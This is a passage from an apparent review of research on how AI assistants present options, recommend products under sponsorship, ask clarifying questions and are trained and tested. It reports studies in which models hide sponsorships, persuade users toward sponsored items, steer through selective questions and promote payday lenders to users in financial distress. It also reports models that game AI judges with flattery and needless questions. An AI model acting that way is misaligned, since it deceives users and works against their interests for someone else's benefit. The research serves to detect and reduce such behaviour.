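| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

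Placement alone did little. Picking at random would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the search figure was not reliably above that. The difference between search and neutral chat could also have been due to chance. Persuasive text added 34 points to the neutral chat's figure, and all five models had similar effects. Placement might matter more for products that people care about less than books.

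A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. In the openly persuasive chat, only 22% of participants noticed any promotion. Those who did were usually right about which books the model had promoted, so most of the difficulty was in noticing the promotion.

The models praised sponsored books lavishly and wrote 67 more words about them on average. But people were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the model attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a developer should check how an assistant describes the options it isn't recommending. When told to hide its intent, a model wrote fuller descriptions of the unsponsored books and still persuaded about twice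 as many people as expected by chance.

Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued their choice, by letting them give up the book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by only 1 point in the search group. (The researchers later had to pay participants the price of the book instead of supplying it, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

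Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models genuinely convinced people. Their findings are weaker evidence that steering did people no harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random from those that matched a person's request, so they should have been about as suitable as the rest, while a real advertiser may have a worse or more expensive product to sell. People also decided whether to keep the book soon after reading the sales pitch, before they had read the book.

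The harm could be much greater for the conference traveller. If persuasive descriptions moved 34% of users from their ideal hotel to Near, those users would lose 66 points on average, and the value of the three-hotel menu would fall from 77 to about 55. Booking Near without asking is worth 67. People may resist persuasion more when the options differ as much as these hotels do, but the menu would be worse than not asking if just over 15% of users were moved.

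### When the instruction is only a hint

Models can also favour a sponsor without being told to persuade anyone. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The company's instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour certain airlines. Each model then recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other.

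Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book it, but every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of the answers that mentioned the alternative, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably, so concealing a sponsor and promoting its product are separate faults that need separate tests.

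Maier and colleagues repeated the two-flight test with ten open-weight models. The models chose the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and most chose it less than half the time. In another test, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The recommendation depended far more on whether the user could afford the more expensive flight than on the company's commission. An assistant that remembers someone's job or income could therefore give richer users worse advice, even if its developer never intended that.

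A travel company may fairly promote its partners, and customers expect this from a salesperson, but the same recommendation is more misleading from an assistant that people consult as an impartial adviser. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which people sought information or practical guidance in nearly half of their conversations with assistants. They tested models older than today's best, and they measured what the models recommended, not what anyone bought.

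### Steering with a question

An assistant can steer users even if the part that makes the recommendation doesn't know who the sponsor is. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones, where pair B comes from the sponsor. The scores are out of 10, and the weights show how much each user cares about each feature.

| Feature | A | B | First user's weight | Second user's weight |
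|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's main strength | 9 | 4 | 68% | 22% |
| Comfort | 4 | 10 | 22% | 68% |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Both users truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and both get B. After a small deduction for B's higher price, B is worth 0.80 to the second user and A only 0.53, so the second user gets the right product. The first user cares most about the feature that the question left out and gets the wrong product, since A is worth 0.76 to them and B only 0.53.

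The recommender reasons correctly here. If it starts with no information about the weights, learning that comfort matters more than battery life raises its estimate of comfort's weight from a third to about a half. On that estimate, B is worth about 0.71 and A about 0.60. The question compares B's main strength with a feature on which the two products are equal, so the usual answer favours B. A question comparing comfort with A's main strength would have distinguished the two users.

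Li tested such questions with simulated shoppers. One language model wrote the question, a program answered it truthfully from preferences fixed in advance, and a separate recommender received the products and the answer but not the sponsor's identity. Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time when Li told the question writer to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The shopper ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

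Li also tried a milder instruction, which said that the platform would benefit from the sponsored product but that the model should stay helpful. The model still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases, and the sponsor's share remained at 40%.

That null result seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that a hint is often enough, but the two tests differed. In Wu and colleagues' test, the model that received the hint also chose the flight, while Li's recommender never received the hint. Li also wrote the questions with GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than any model Wu and colleagues used.

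The test is small and artificial. The 40 cases are 20 situations run twice, with a different sponsor each time, and all follow one template of two products and three features. Li invented the shoppers' preferences and explicitly asked for the harmful questions. The result shows that a selective question can steer a recommendation, but not that any shopping service asks such questions. Real shoppers might also reply, "Comfort, but mostly I care about the sound," which the simulated ones couldn't do. This is another reason to put a free-text box beside the buttons.

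Advertisers may want to pay for the questions an assistant asks. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) works out how a platform could sell them. In one example, a user asks about running shoes, and the platform doesn't know how experienced the user is or whether they run on roads or trails. A sale is worth $50 to an advertiser of professional trail shoes and $30 to an advertiser of road shoes for beginners.

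If the platform doesn't ask the user anything, the better advert is worth $15 to its advertiser on average. Suppose the platform first shows a clickable suggestion, "I am looking for trail running shoes." If the user clicks it, the trail advert is worth $30, and if not, the road advert is worth $18. Each happens half the time, so the average is $24. The narrower suggestion "I am an experienced trail runner" averages only about $20, so the platform would show the broader one.

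The runner benefits too in this example, because the advert fits where they run. But Bhawalkar and colleagues' measure of welfare counts only the value to advertisers. Asking "Are your old shoes worn out?" could save the runner the price of a new pair, yet it would score badly because no advertiser makes a sale when the answer is no.

Bhawalkar and colleagues also compare a single auction for both the question and the advert with two separate auctions. In the single auction, advertisers do best by bidding what a sale is worth to them, and the platform picks the most valuable combination. Separate auctions can be arbitrarily less efficient. So in the best arrangement for advertisers, the choice of question depends on advertising revenue, which a user might want to prevent. Bhawalkar and colleagues warn that steering conversations this way would need great care. They add that the policies of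 most popular search engines keep advertising revenue out of suggested searches, though the AI search company Perplexity has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

### Steering the assistant itself

An assistant can't avoid steering by booking a hotel without a menu, because the websites it books through can sway its own choice.

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents, built on six models, to a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one of two products in six categories. In some runs the shop had already selected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Decision Models*, ran a similar test on three "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing any text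 and are much faster and cheaper. The table shows how often each kind of agent chose the product that the shop was promoting:

| Agent | No cue | Preselected | "Highest customer satisfaction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models without reasoning | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models with high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

Extra reasoning made the language models slightly less likely to keep a preselected product and slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label. Following the label is defensible, since the user had stated no preferences and satisfied customers are some evidence of quality. Keeping a product because the shop had preselected it is harder to defend.

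People also respond to such cues, but often less strongly. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, showed pairs of products to 17 models in more than 80,000 trials, adding lines such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of the two products. These lines moved the choices of 30 human participants by about 10 percentage points. On the same pairs, they moved GPT-5 by 13 points, GPT-4o by 31 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 37.

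When the two products had the same price and rating, the effect on GPT-5 rose to 53 points. A seller's cue therefore seems to matter most when the options are otherwise close, which is also when an assistant is most likely to decide that it needn't ask. When Cherep and colleagues told the agent that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations, cues of that kind lost nearly all their effect. An assistant that knows a traveller sleeps badly may likewise give less weight to a "best seller" badge.

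In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measure in money how much a cue affects a model's choice. They add the cue to one of two matched products and raise that product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim that a product was a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a price about 13% higher, which would be £18 on a £140 room. For Claude Sonnet, it offset less than 2%. An expert's recommendation was worth 20% with GPT-4o and less than 2% with Claude Sonnet. These tests covered only headphones and coffee machines, mostly with older models, but the differences between models suggest that a developer should repeat the tests after changing models.

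### How well the remedies work

A "Sponsored" label is the most familiar remedy. In the eBook experiments, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% when participants saw both a label and a warning. This difference could be due to chance, since the published standard errors suggest the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to no fall. The two groups were also recruited in different months, one in January and the other in February. Labels roughly doubled the detection score, and people arguably have a right to know about a sponsor whether or not it changes what they pick. But the model kept persuading people as before, and it sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

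Keeping the recommendation separate from revenue looks more promising. Salvi and colleagues propose this without testing it, but their neutral chat gives some indirect support. In that chat, sponsorship affected the order of the books but not the text, and few extra people chose a sponsored book. A company can't get this separation just by telling the model to ignore the company's interests. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only for the customer, many recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often.

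Li's test shows that the separation must also cover the questions, since a recommender that knew nothing about the sponsor still favoured it. The separation must cover the search too. If every hotel on the list the assistant receives has paid to be there, ranking them impartially won't help a traveller who would have preferred a hotel that didn't pay.

A platform could instead keep adverts in the answer but screen them. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) sets a minimum bid that rises with the quality of the advert-free answer and falls with the advert's relevance. This keeps out adverts whose value doesn't justify the damage to the answer. But an advertiser with a less relevant product can still get in by bidding more. Li also objects that how well an answer preserves its original meaning doesn't measure what the user gains.

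Another remedy is for the assistant to say what it left out. For the traveller, one line would often be enough, such as "I didn't list a hotel at £80 because it's an hour away by bus." An assistant that searches only paying partners should say so, because a list of rejected hotels would otherwise suggest that it had searched more widely. None of these experiments tested such a line.

Maier and colleagues come closest, with a request that users can add themselves. It asks the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across the ten open-weight models, this reduced sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight probably accounts for most of the reduction, although the paper's title credits the table. A similar instruction without a table brought the rate down to 2.4%. Asking for the lowest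 price doesn't protect a traveller who cares about quiet, and the remedy also depends on users knowing they need it.

Audits can find problems that users can't see. Li had an AI judge examine 20 of the cases with selective questions. The judge found the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, including five in which the shopper had lost a substantial amount. It also found that none of the 20 questions covered the main trade-off between the products. An auditor would therefore miss this kind of steering by reading only the recommendations, but might catch it by reading the questions. Auditors can also change which product pays and see whether the advice changes. Salvi and colleagues want independent auditors to see companies' instructions to their models, which would show whether a company had ordered the steering.

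Li also tested an automatic safeguard. After each answer, it calculates the most that any shopper who might have given that answer could lose by following the recommendation. If that loss is too large, the assistant asks a second, neutral question. The safeguard nearly eliminated the harm, but the assistant had to ask the second question in 60% of the cases with selective questions. Asking the neutral question at the start worked just as well and took less of the shopper's time.

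### What the law covers

The main US federal law here is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. The commission that enforces it has said that a company can break the law by presenting a ranking as objective when it depends on undisclosed payments, hiding fees, making unfair price comparisons, or repeating a prompt until people give in. Wu and colleagues relate their tests to these statements. The Act applies to what a company does, whatever technology it uses, so it covers assistants. Wu and colleagues describe the models' failure to disclose sponsors as a potential violation. A company could comply by adding a label, but the eBook results suggest that this would protect few buyers.

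Three EU laws are relevant:

- The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information. It specifically bans search results that hide paid placement. It covers any business that deals with consumers, so it should apply to an assistant that recommends hotels for a commission.
- The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that impair their ability to choose freely. It defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and shares it with the public. That describes a marketplace or a booking site with listings, but a private conversation with an assistant fits the definition less clearly.
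- The AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, but only if they seriously distort someone's decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It has a similar ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Steering a traveller to a slightly worse hotel would rarely count as significant harm under the AI Act, but steering a borrower to a worse loan could. Maier and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe serious money problems. The models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

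A selective question is probably the hardest kind of steering to challenge under any of these laws. The assistant says nothing false, and the user gets the product their own answer pointed to. A regulator would have to show that leaving out the other question misled people, which would probably require the assistant's instructions and a large sample of its conversations.

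## Training an assistant to offer options well

Even an assistant with no sponsor may guess too often, because the usual training method favours replies that look complete. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same request, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. The assistant then learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

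Suppose a rater compares "I've booked the hotel by the venue" with "What matters most to you in a hotel?" The booking looks finished, while the question still needs an answer from the user. That answer may lead to a better hotel, but the rater never sees what happens after the question.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggested that this was why models seldom asked. They called it speculation, but one of their experiments supports it. They trained three models to ask better questions, using a reward model built from over 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The quality of the final answers rose by 2.4 points out of 100 for one model and changed by less than a point for the other two. When they instead judged each question by what happened after the user answered it, all three models scored 4 to 6 points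 higher than with the reward model.

### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang and colleagues used factual questions that people had answered differently, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. When the model asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied and the model gave a final answer. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users who wanted that answer, and ties went to the direct answer. In the hotel example, booking Near would score 50%, and a question that led every user to the right hotel would score 100%.

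This training was better at teaching the models what to ask than when to ask. When one model could choose whether to ask, it did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for asking at random equally often. The tie rule is also the only penalty for asking, so a question that satisfies one more user in a hundred scores higher than a direct answer, even if it wastes the time of the other 99.

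In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) looked further ahead and took the user's effort into account. For each possible reply, they continued the conversation with a simulated user and scored the quality of the finished work, minus a penalty for the amount of text, plus another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and computation.

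In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated that reply above one that asked questions first, but the longer-term score was much higher for the reply that asked questions.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on writing, coding and mathematics. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the better of two untrained versions, but the starting scores were low. On coding, for example, the share of tests passed rose from 11% to 13%.

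Their study with real users is more persuasive. In it, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%, so its questions seem to have saved more time than they took. Some people still complained that it asked for information they had already given.

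CollabLLM also asked for clarification too often when Wu and colleagues tested it on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on. Training raised the share of ambiguous questions it asked about from 16% to 53%, but it also raised the share of clear ones from 10% to 28%. If every correct decision about whether to ask counts equally, the training helps only when more than about a third of requests are ambiguous.

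### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

CIGAsk, a training method from Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, deals with this by rewarding the decision to ask separately from the content of the question. It works as follows:

1. The model first imitates about 1,300 example conversations.
2. It then makes five attempts at each request. In each attempt it can think, ask up to three questions, and answer. A simulated user, who knows what the request meant, replies to the questions.
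3. The final answer earns between 0 and 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer.
4. Each question earns a reward for information. A frozen model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities, limited to between −0.5 and 2, times 0.3.
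5. If the request was ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for having asked and loses 0.3 for not having asked. If the request was clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly.
6. The training algorithm compares the five attempts and makes the more successful behaviour more likely.

One user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. The trained model asks, "Which period are you asking about?" and the user replies 2019. Suppose the frozen model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without that reply and 0.6 with it. The gain is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = ln 3, or about 1.10, so the reward for the question is 0.33.

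An untrained model instead asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. If the probability stays at 0.2, such a question earns no information reward, but it would still earn the 0.3 bonus for asking about an ambiguous request. Without the information reward, the model would have less reason to ask a more specific question.

Li and colleagues tested the contribution of each reward on 1,952 questions about company finances, using a model with seven billion parameters:

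| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Answer score after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |
| Information only | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Bonus for asking only | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus mostly determines whether the model asks, and the information reward makes its questions more useful. But together they also produce more needless questions. A rough explanation is that the model earns 0.33 when a reply triples the probability of the right answer, slightly more than the 0.3 penalty for asking about a clear request. Only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were clear. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear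 ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some differences may be due to chance.

The need to freeze the scoring model is less certain. When Li and colleagues let the model in training score its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607. But Deng and colleagues got good results using the model in training as the scorer. Their small model went from asking 4.2 questions per task to 1.3, while the success rate of the agent it was helping rose from 14.9% to 17.8%.

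CIGAsk needs training requests labeled with the correct answer and whether the request is ambiguous. Ordinary hotel requests have neither label. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary, but this method would label the hotel request as clear if the model always picked Near.

### Which missing details matter

A question can also be impossible for the user to answer, even if the answer would be useful. A traveller can say whether noise wakes them, but probably not how many decibels they can sleep through. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this problem in *Asking What Matters*, using bug reports.

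They made three incomplete versions of each of 500 reports, leaving out different details, and had a coding agent attempt repairs from a random sample of 700 versions. The agent succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with 43.8% with the full reports. To find out which details mattered most, they used Shapley values, which average how much each detail adds to the result across every possible order of adding the details. Error messages and similar evidence of the fault mattered about twice as much as details of how to fix it, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

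They then trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for the coding agent to put to the user. Its reward comes from four checks on each set of questions:

- Redundancy: does the report already contain the answers?
- Variety: are the questions nearly the same as each other, or as those asked about other faults?
- Answerability: could the user answer them, judging by the original report?
- Relevance: do they cover the kinds of detail that matter most?

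Each check produces a score, and the reward is the average of these scores. A set that scores below the required level on any check earns nothing and skips the rest. The order of the checks matters because a redundant question is very easy to answer. If the report says that a program failed with exit code 1, the model could otherwise earn credit by asking what the exit code was.

On 250 incomplete reports that CLARITI hadn't trained on, the agent repaired 22.4% of faults without asking anything and 41.6% with the full report. With CLARITI's questions it repaired 36.8%, and with GPT-5's 35.6%, a difference of only three faults. But CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. Without the relevance check the agent repaired 32.0%, and without the answerability check only 24.4%, so asking questions that users can't answer removed nearly all the benefit.

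Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that repairs stopped improving as the number of questions grew, while the share that users could answer fell. That could partly be because vaguer reports attract more questions. Deng and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased further. Extra questions can hurt the result as well as annoy the user, perhaps because irrelevant replies distract the agent.

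### Whether instructions are enough

Instead of training the assistant, a developer could write "ask when the request is unclear" in its instructions. This worked badly in the CIGAsk tests, where a model that could choose whether to ask did so for 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. In Wu and colleagues' study, people using a model instructed to ask questions complained of repetition, and those using CollabLLM finished 15.6% sooner.

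Those were small, older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer service tasks. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by about 16%, but the average task score fell from 49.4 to 47.0. A fixed limit of one to three questions reduced the burden by 54%, but the score fell to 44.7. Instructions have some effect, and a developer who cares more about interruptions than about task scores can enforce a limit without retraining the model.

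### From questions to menus

The methods above all train a model to ask questions or answer directly, but none rewards it for choosing a good set of options, such as hotels. Other researchers train models to produce whole sets, mainly for recommendations. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) trains a system to assemble lists of recommendations, using a reward model that learns from users' past responses to whole lists. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) rewards each suggested search separately, and the set as a whole for covering different things the user might want.

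*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training an assistant to offer menus. It rewards a set of options by how good its best option is for the user. Averaged over users, this reward is the expected utility of selection if users choose without error. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant suggests three national parks for a weekend near Seattle. Replacing one park with a factory tour helps users who don't like the outdoors, even though the tour is less popular.

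Ordinary training would give every option in the set the same reward, so a poor option would be rewarded for appearing beside a good one. Ai and colleagues instead divide the reward using Shapley values. If Near is worth 100 to a traveller who cares most about closeness, Cheap 50 and Quiet 40, then Near would get 68 points, Cheap 18 and Quiet 13. They report better results than ordinary training on summaries, code and film recommendations.

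However, Shapley values do little to discourage duplicates. If the assistant replaced Cheap with a second hotel just like Near, the copy would get about 28 points, averaged over the three kinds of traveller, compared with 29 for Cheap, even though Cheap adds 12 to the menu's value and the copy adds nothing. Ai and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the model to make its options distinct. Their reward also has no penalty for interrupting the user or for each extra option, so training on it can't teach an assistant when to skip the menu.

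### A possible reward for menus

The following design is an inference from this research and the earlier calculations, and none of these papers tests it. The assistant's reward would be the value of what the user ends up with, minus the costs of getting there:

reward = U(θ, x) − c − k × n

Here x is the hotel the user gets, θ is what they care about, c is the penalty for interrupting them, k is the penalty for each option they have to read, and n is the number of options. Neither penalty applies if the assistant acts without asking. Zhang and colleagues use a similar score to evaluate agents in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They subtract a penalty for each question, and the penalty is larger if the question is hard to read or unnecessary.

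With the earlier costs of 8 and 5, a simulated traveller who cares most about closeness would give a reward of 100 if the assistant booked Near and 77 if it offered all three hotels. One who cares most about quiet would give 30 if it booked Near and 77 if it offered all three. Offering all three would average 77 and booking Near would average 67, so the assistant would learn to offer all three. But if 80% of the simulated travellers cared most about closeness, it would learn to book Near without asking. The mix of users in training therefore has to resemble the mix of real users.

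The developer could credit each option with the value the menu would lose without it, minus the 5 points for reading it. Near would earn 20, Quiet 13 and Cheap 7, while a copy of Near would earn −5. An irreversible action without permission would still need a separate penalty.

### How rewards go wrong

The main difficulty is measuring U. A simulated traveller has known preferences, but real travellers don't score each hotel, so a developer will be tempted to reward something easier to count.

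Rewarding questions directly is one mistake. If the developer added 15 points whenever the assistant offered the menu, the assistant would keep offering it until it was 88% sure that the user cares most about closeness, instead of booking Near at 65%. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes this kind of problem in practice. Models trained to please a small AI judge added unnecessary clarifying questions and wrote overly long replies. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones.

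Rewarding information is safer but can also fail. *InfoPO* (2026) warns that a model could ask "Could you tell me more?" because long replies change its next step a great deal, even if they omit the missing detail. Deng and colleagues found that a simulated user encourages this if it reveals everything in response to a vague question, so they used one that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant. *IntentRL* (2026) also penalises repeated and off-topic questions, and increases the penalty as they accumulate.

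Rewarding an assistant when users accept the marked option gives it a reason to steer them. It would get more reward by offering Near beside a dormitory bed and a £600 suite than beside Quiet and Cheap, but the half of users who prefer Quiet or Cheap would lose those options. Rewarding clicks or purchases creates the same problem.

Over many conversations, an assistant could also change what the user wants. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually moves users towards choices that benefit someone else, then appears to be serving the users' own wishes.

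Satisfaction ratings can reward flattery. An assistant that replies "Great choice!" may get a better rating than one that mentions the bar opposite Near, especially if it asks for the rating straight after the booking. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, one model learned to get higher scores from its AI judge through repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. The developer would learn more about the hotel from a rating after the stay, but that rating still wouldn't cover the hotels the traveller never saw. The developer could also check whether users cancel, switch or complain, and show some users an unmarked menu for comparison.

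### Learning standing preferences

An assistant can also reduce interruptions by remembering what a user generally wants. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) uses the term "standing rule" for a long-term preference that settles a recurring decision. In one of its tests, the agent mostly finishes the current task, then asks exactly one question about such a rule. A booking assistant, for example, might ask, "Do you usually want the closest hotel?"

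Using the earlier figures, that question takes 13 points of the user's effort. If the answer lets the assistant book the right hotel on the next trip without a menu, it saves 23 points. Asking is therefore worthwhile for someone likely to travel again, as long as the rule holds. If a traveller has said they prefer to be close, the assistant should book Near without asking only when it is more than about 65% sure that the preference applies to this trip.

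Users may also have a standing preference about whether they are offered options. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) includes a setting for whether the user wants one recommendation or several options with their trade-offs. If the user wants one recommendation, the assistant must not name an alternative, even to justify its pick. That suits people who don't want to choose, but it also prevents the assistant from saying something useful, such as "there's a quieter one for the same price".

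Even a stored preference for short answers can have this effect. *Remembered as Brief* found it in up to 38% of a model's answers. Training should therefore treat "keep it short", "choose for me" and "don't tell me about alternatives" as different requests.

Capable models don't reliably learn standing preferences from experience. Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, had models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommend ten products in a row to the same simulated customer. The recommendations didn't improve from one product to the next, and GPT-5.4 asked roughly the same number of questions each time.

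The conversations did contain useful information. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly kept the best of five attempts and used it as the starting point for the next product, the recommendations improved and the number of questions fell. The questions also moved from single features, such as whether a product should be solar-powered, to confirming broader preferences, such as for natural and sustainable materials. An assistant's memory should likewise record that a user sleeps badly and pays more for quiet, rather than the name of a quiet hotel.

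*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) has an agent do something similar by rewriting its notes about the user after each session. The agent is told to keep the notes brief and include only preferences it is sure about.

### Noticing that a preference has changed

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) studied records of people's online activity and found that most preferences were fairly lasting. Of 1,554 patterns, 77% strengthened through repeated use and 13% faded. An assistant that never revised its notes would therefore be right fairly often, but wrong about a substantial minority of preferences.

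Many assistants search their memories for text that resembles the current request. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) considers this a structural limitation when preferences change. A two-year-old note saying "I like a short walk" resembles a hotel request as closely as last month's "I'd rather be somewhere quiet". *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) compares this search with a summary that the agent updates, crossing out old preferences. For one user whose tastes changed, the summary scored 0.18 higher over 20 tasks, mainly because the search often missed stored preferences.

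*Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compares a recent average with a longer, smoothed history and responds when they differ enough. Suppose each trip scores 1 if the traveller chooses the closest hotel and 0 otherwise. After many trips at 1, the traveller chooses somewhere quieter twice. The average of the last three trips falls to 0.33, while the smoothed history, which gives 90% of its weight to earlier trips, falls only to 0.81. With a threshold of 0.4, the assistant would detect the change after the second quiet trip, when the gap is 0.48.

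Two trips may be months apart, so the assistant shouldn't rely on averages alone. A direct statement, a cancelled booking or a change in who is paying should make it check sooner. It shouldn't count its own bookings as evidence of what the traveller prefers. If it books Near every time and the traveller never objects, the record will seem to show a growing preference for Near, even if the traveller has stopped reading the messages. An occasional menu would give the assistant fresh evidence, and so would a short question such as "You chose somewhere quieter on your last two trips. Should I look for that from now on?"

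## Testing when an assistant asks and what it offers

Developers need to check that a trained assistant asks about the right requests. It can fail by guessing when it should have asked, or by asking when it should have gone ahead. A test of only unclear requests can't catch needless questions, because an assistant that asked about everything would get a perfect score. Some researchers therefore use paired cases, two versions of a task that differ in one detail, so that only one version needs a question.

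The hotel request has two versions, with the same city, dates and three hotels. In one, the assistant has no information about the traveller's preferences and should offer options. In the other, it has a note from last week that says "I sleep badly, so always put me somewhere quiet," and should book the quiet hotel. An assistant that always asks, or never does, gets only one version in each pair right, so it gets no complete pairs. If it asks at random with probability p, whatever the request, it gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

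### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 requests, 40 of which are unclear enough to need a question. The assistant asks about 50 requests, including 30 of the unclear ones. Its recall, the share of unclear requests it asked about, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its questions that were needed, is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

Whether that is good enough depends on how much each mistake costs the user. If a missed question costs 10 points and a needless one costs 2, the totals are:

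| Policy | Missed questions | Needless questions | Right decisions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This assistant | 10 | 20 | 70% | 140 |
| Always ask | 0 | 60 | 40% | 120 |
| Never ask | 40 | 0 | 60% | 400 |

The assistant makes the highest number of correct decisions, but users would lose less if it always asked. The assistant also has a higher F1, the combined score that Matsnev used, at 0.67 compared with 0.57 for always asking. With these error counts, the assistant does better than always asking only if a missed question is less than four times as bad as a needless one.

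The best policy also depends on how many requests need a question. Suppose only 10 of the 100 do, and the assistant is as good as before at recognising each kind. On average it fails to ask 2.5 needed questions and asks 30 needless ones, for a loss of 85. Always asking now loses 180 and never asking loses 100, so the assistant does best of the three, even though its precision has dropped to 20%. Paired tests contain equal numbers of each kind of request, so a developer should reweight the results to match real requests before choosing a policy.

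Someone also has to decide which requests needed a question. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had three computer science students label 156 scenarios by whether an assistant should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. At least two students agreed on 149 scenarios, but all three agreed on only 79. When labelers disagree that often, a small difference between two assistants' scores may not mean much.

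### Results from paired tests

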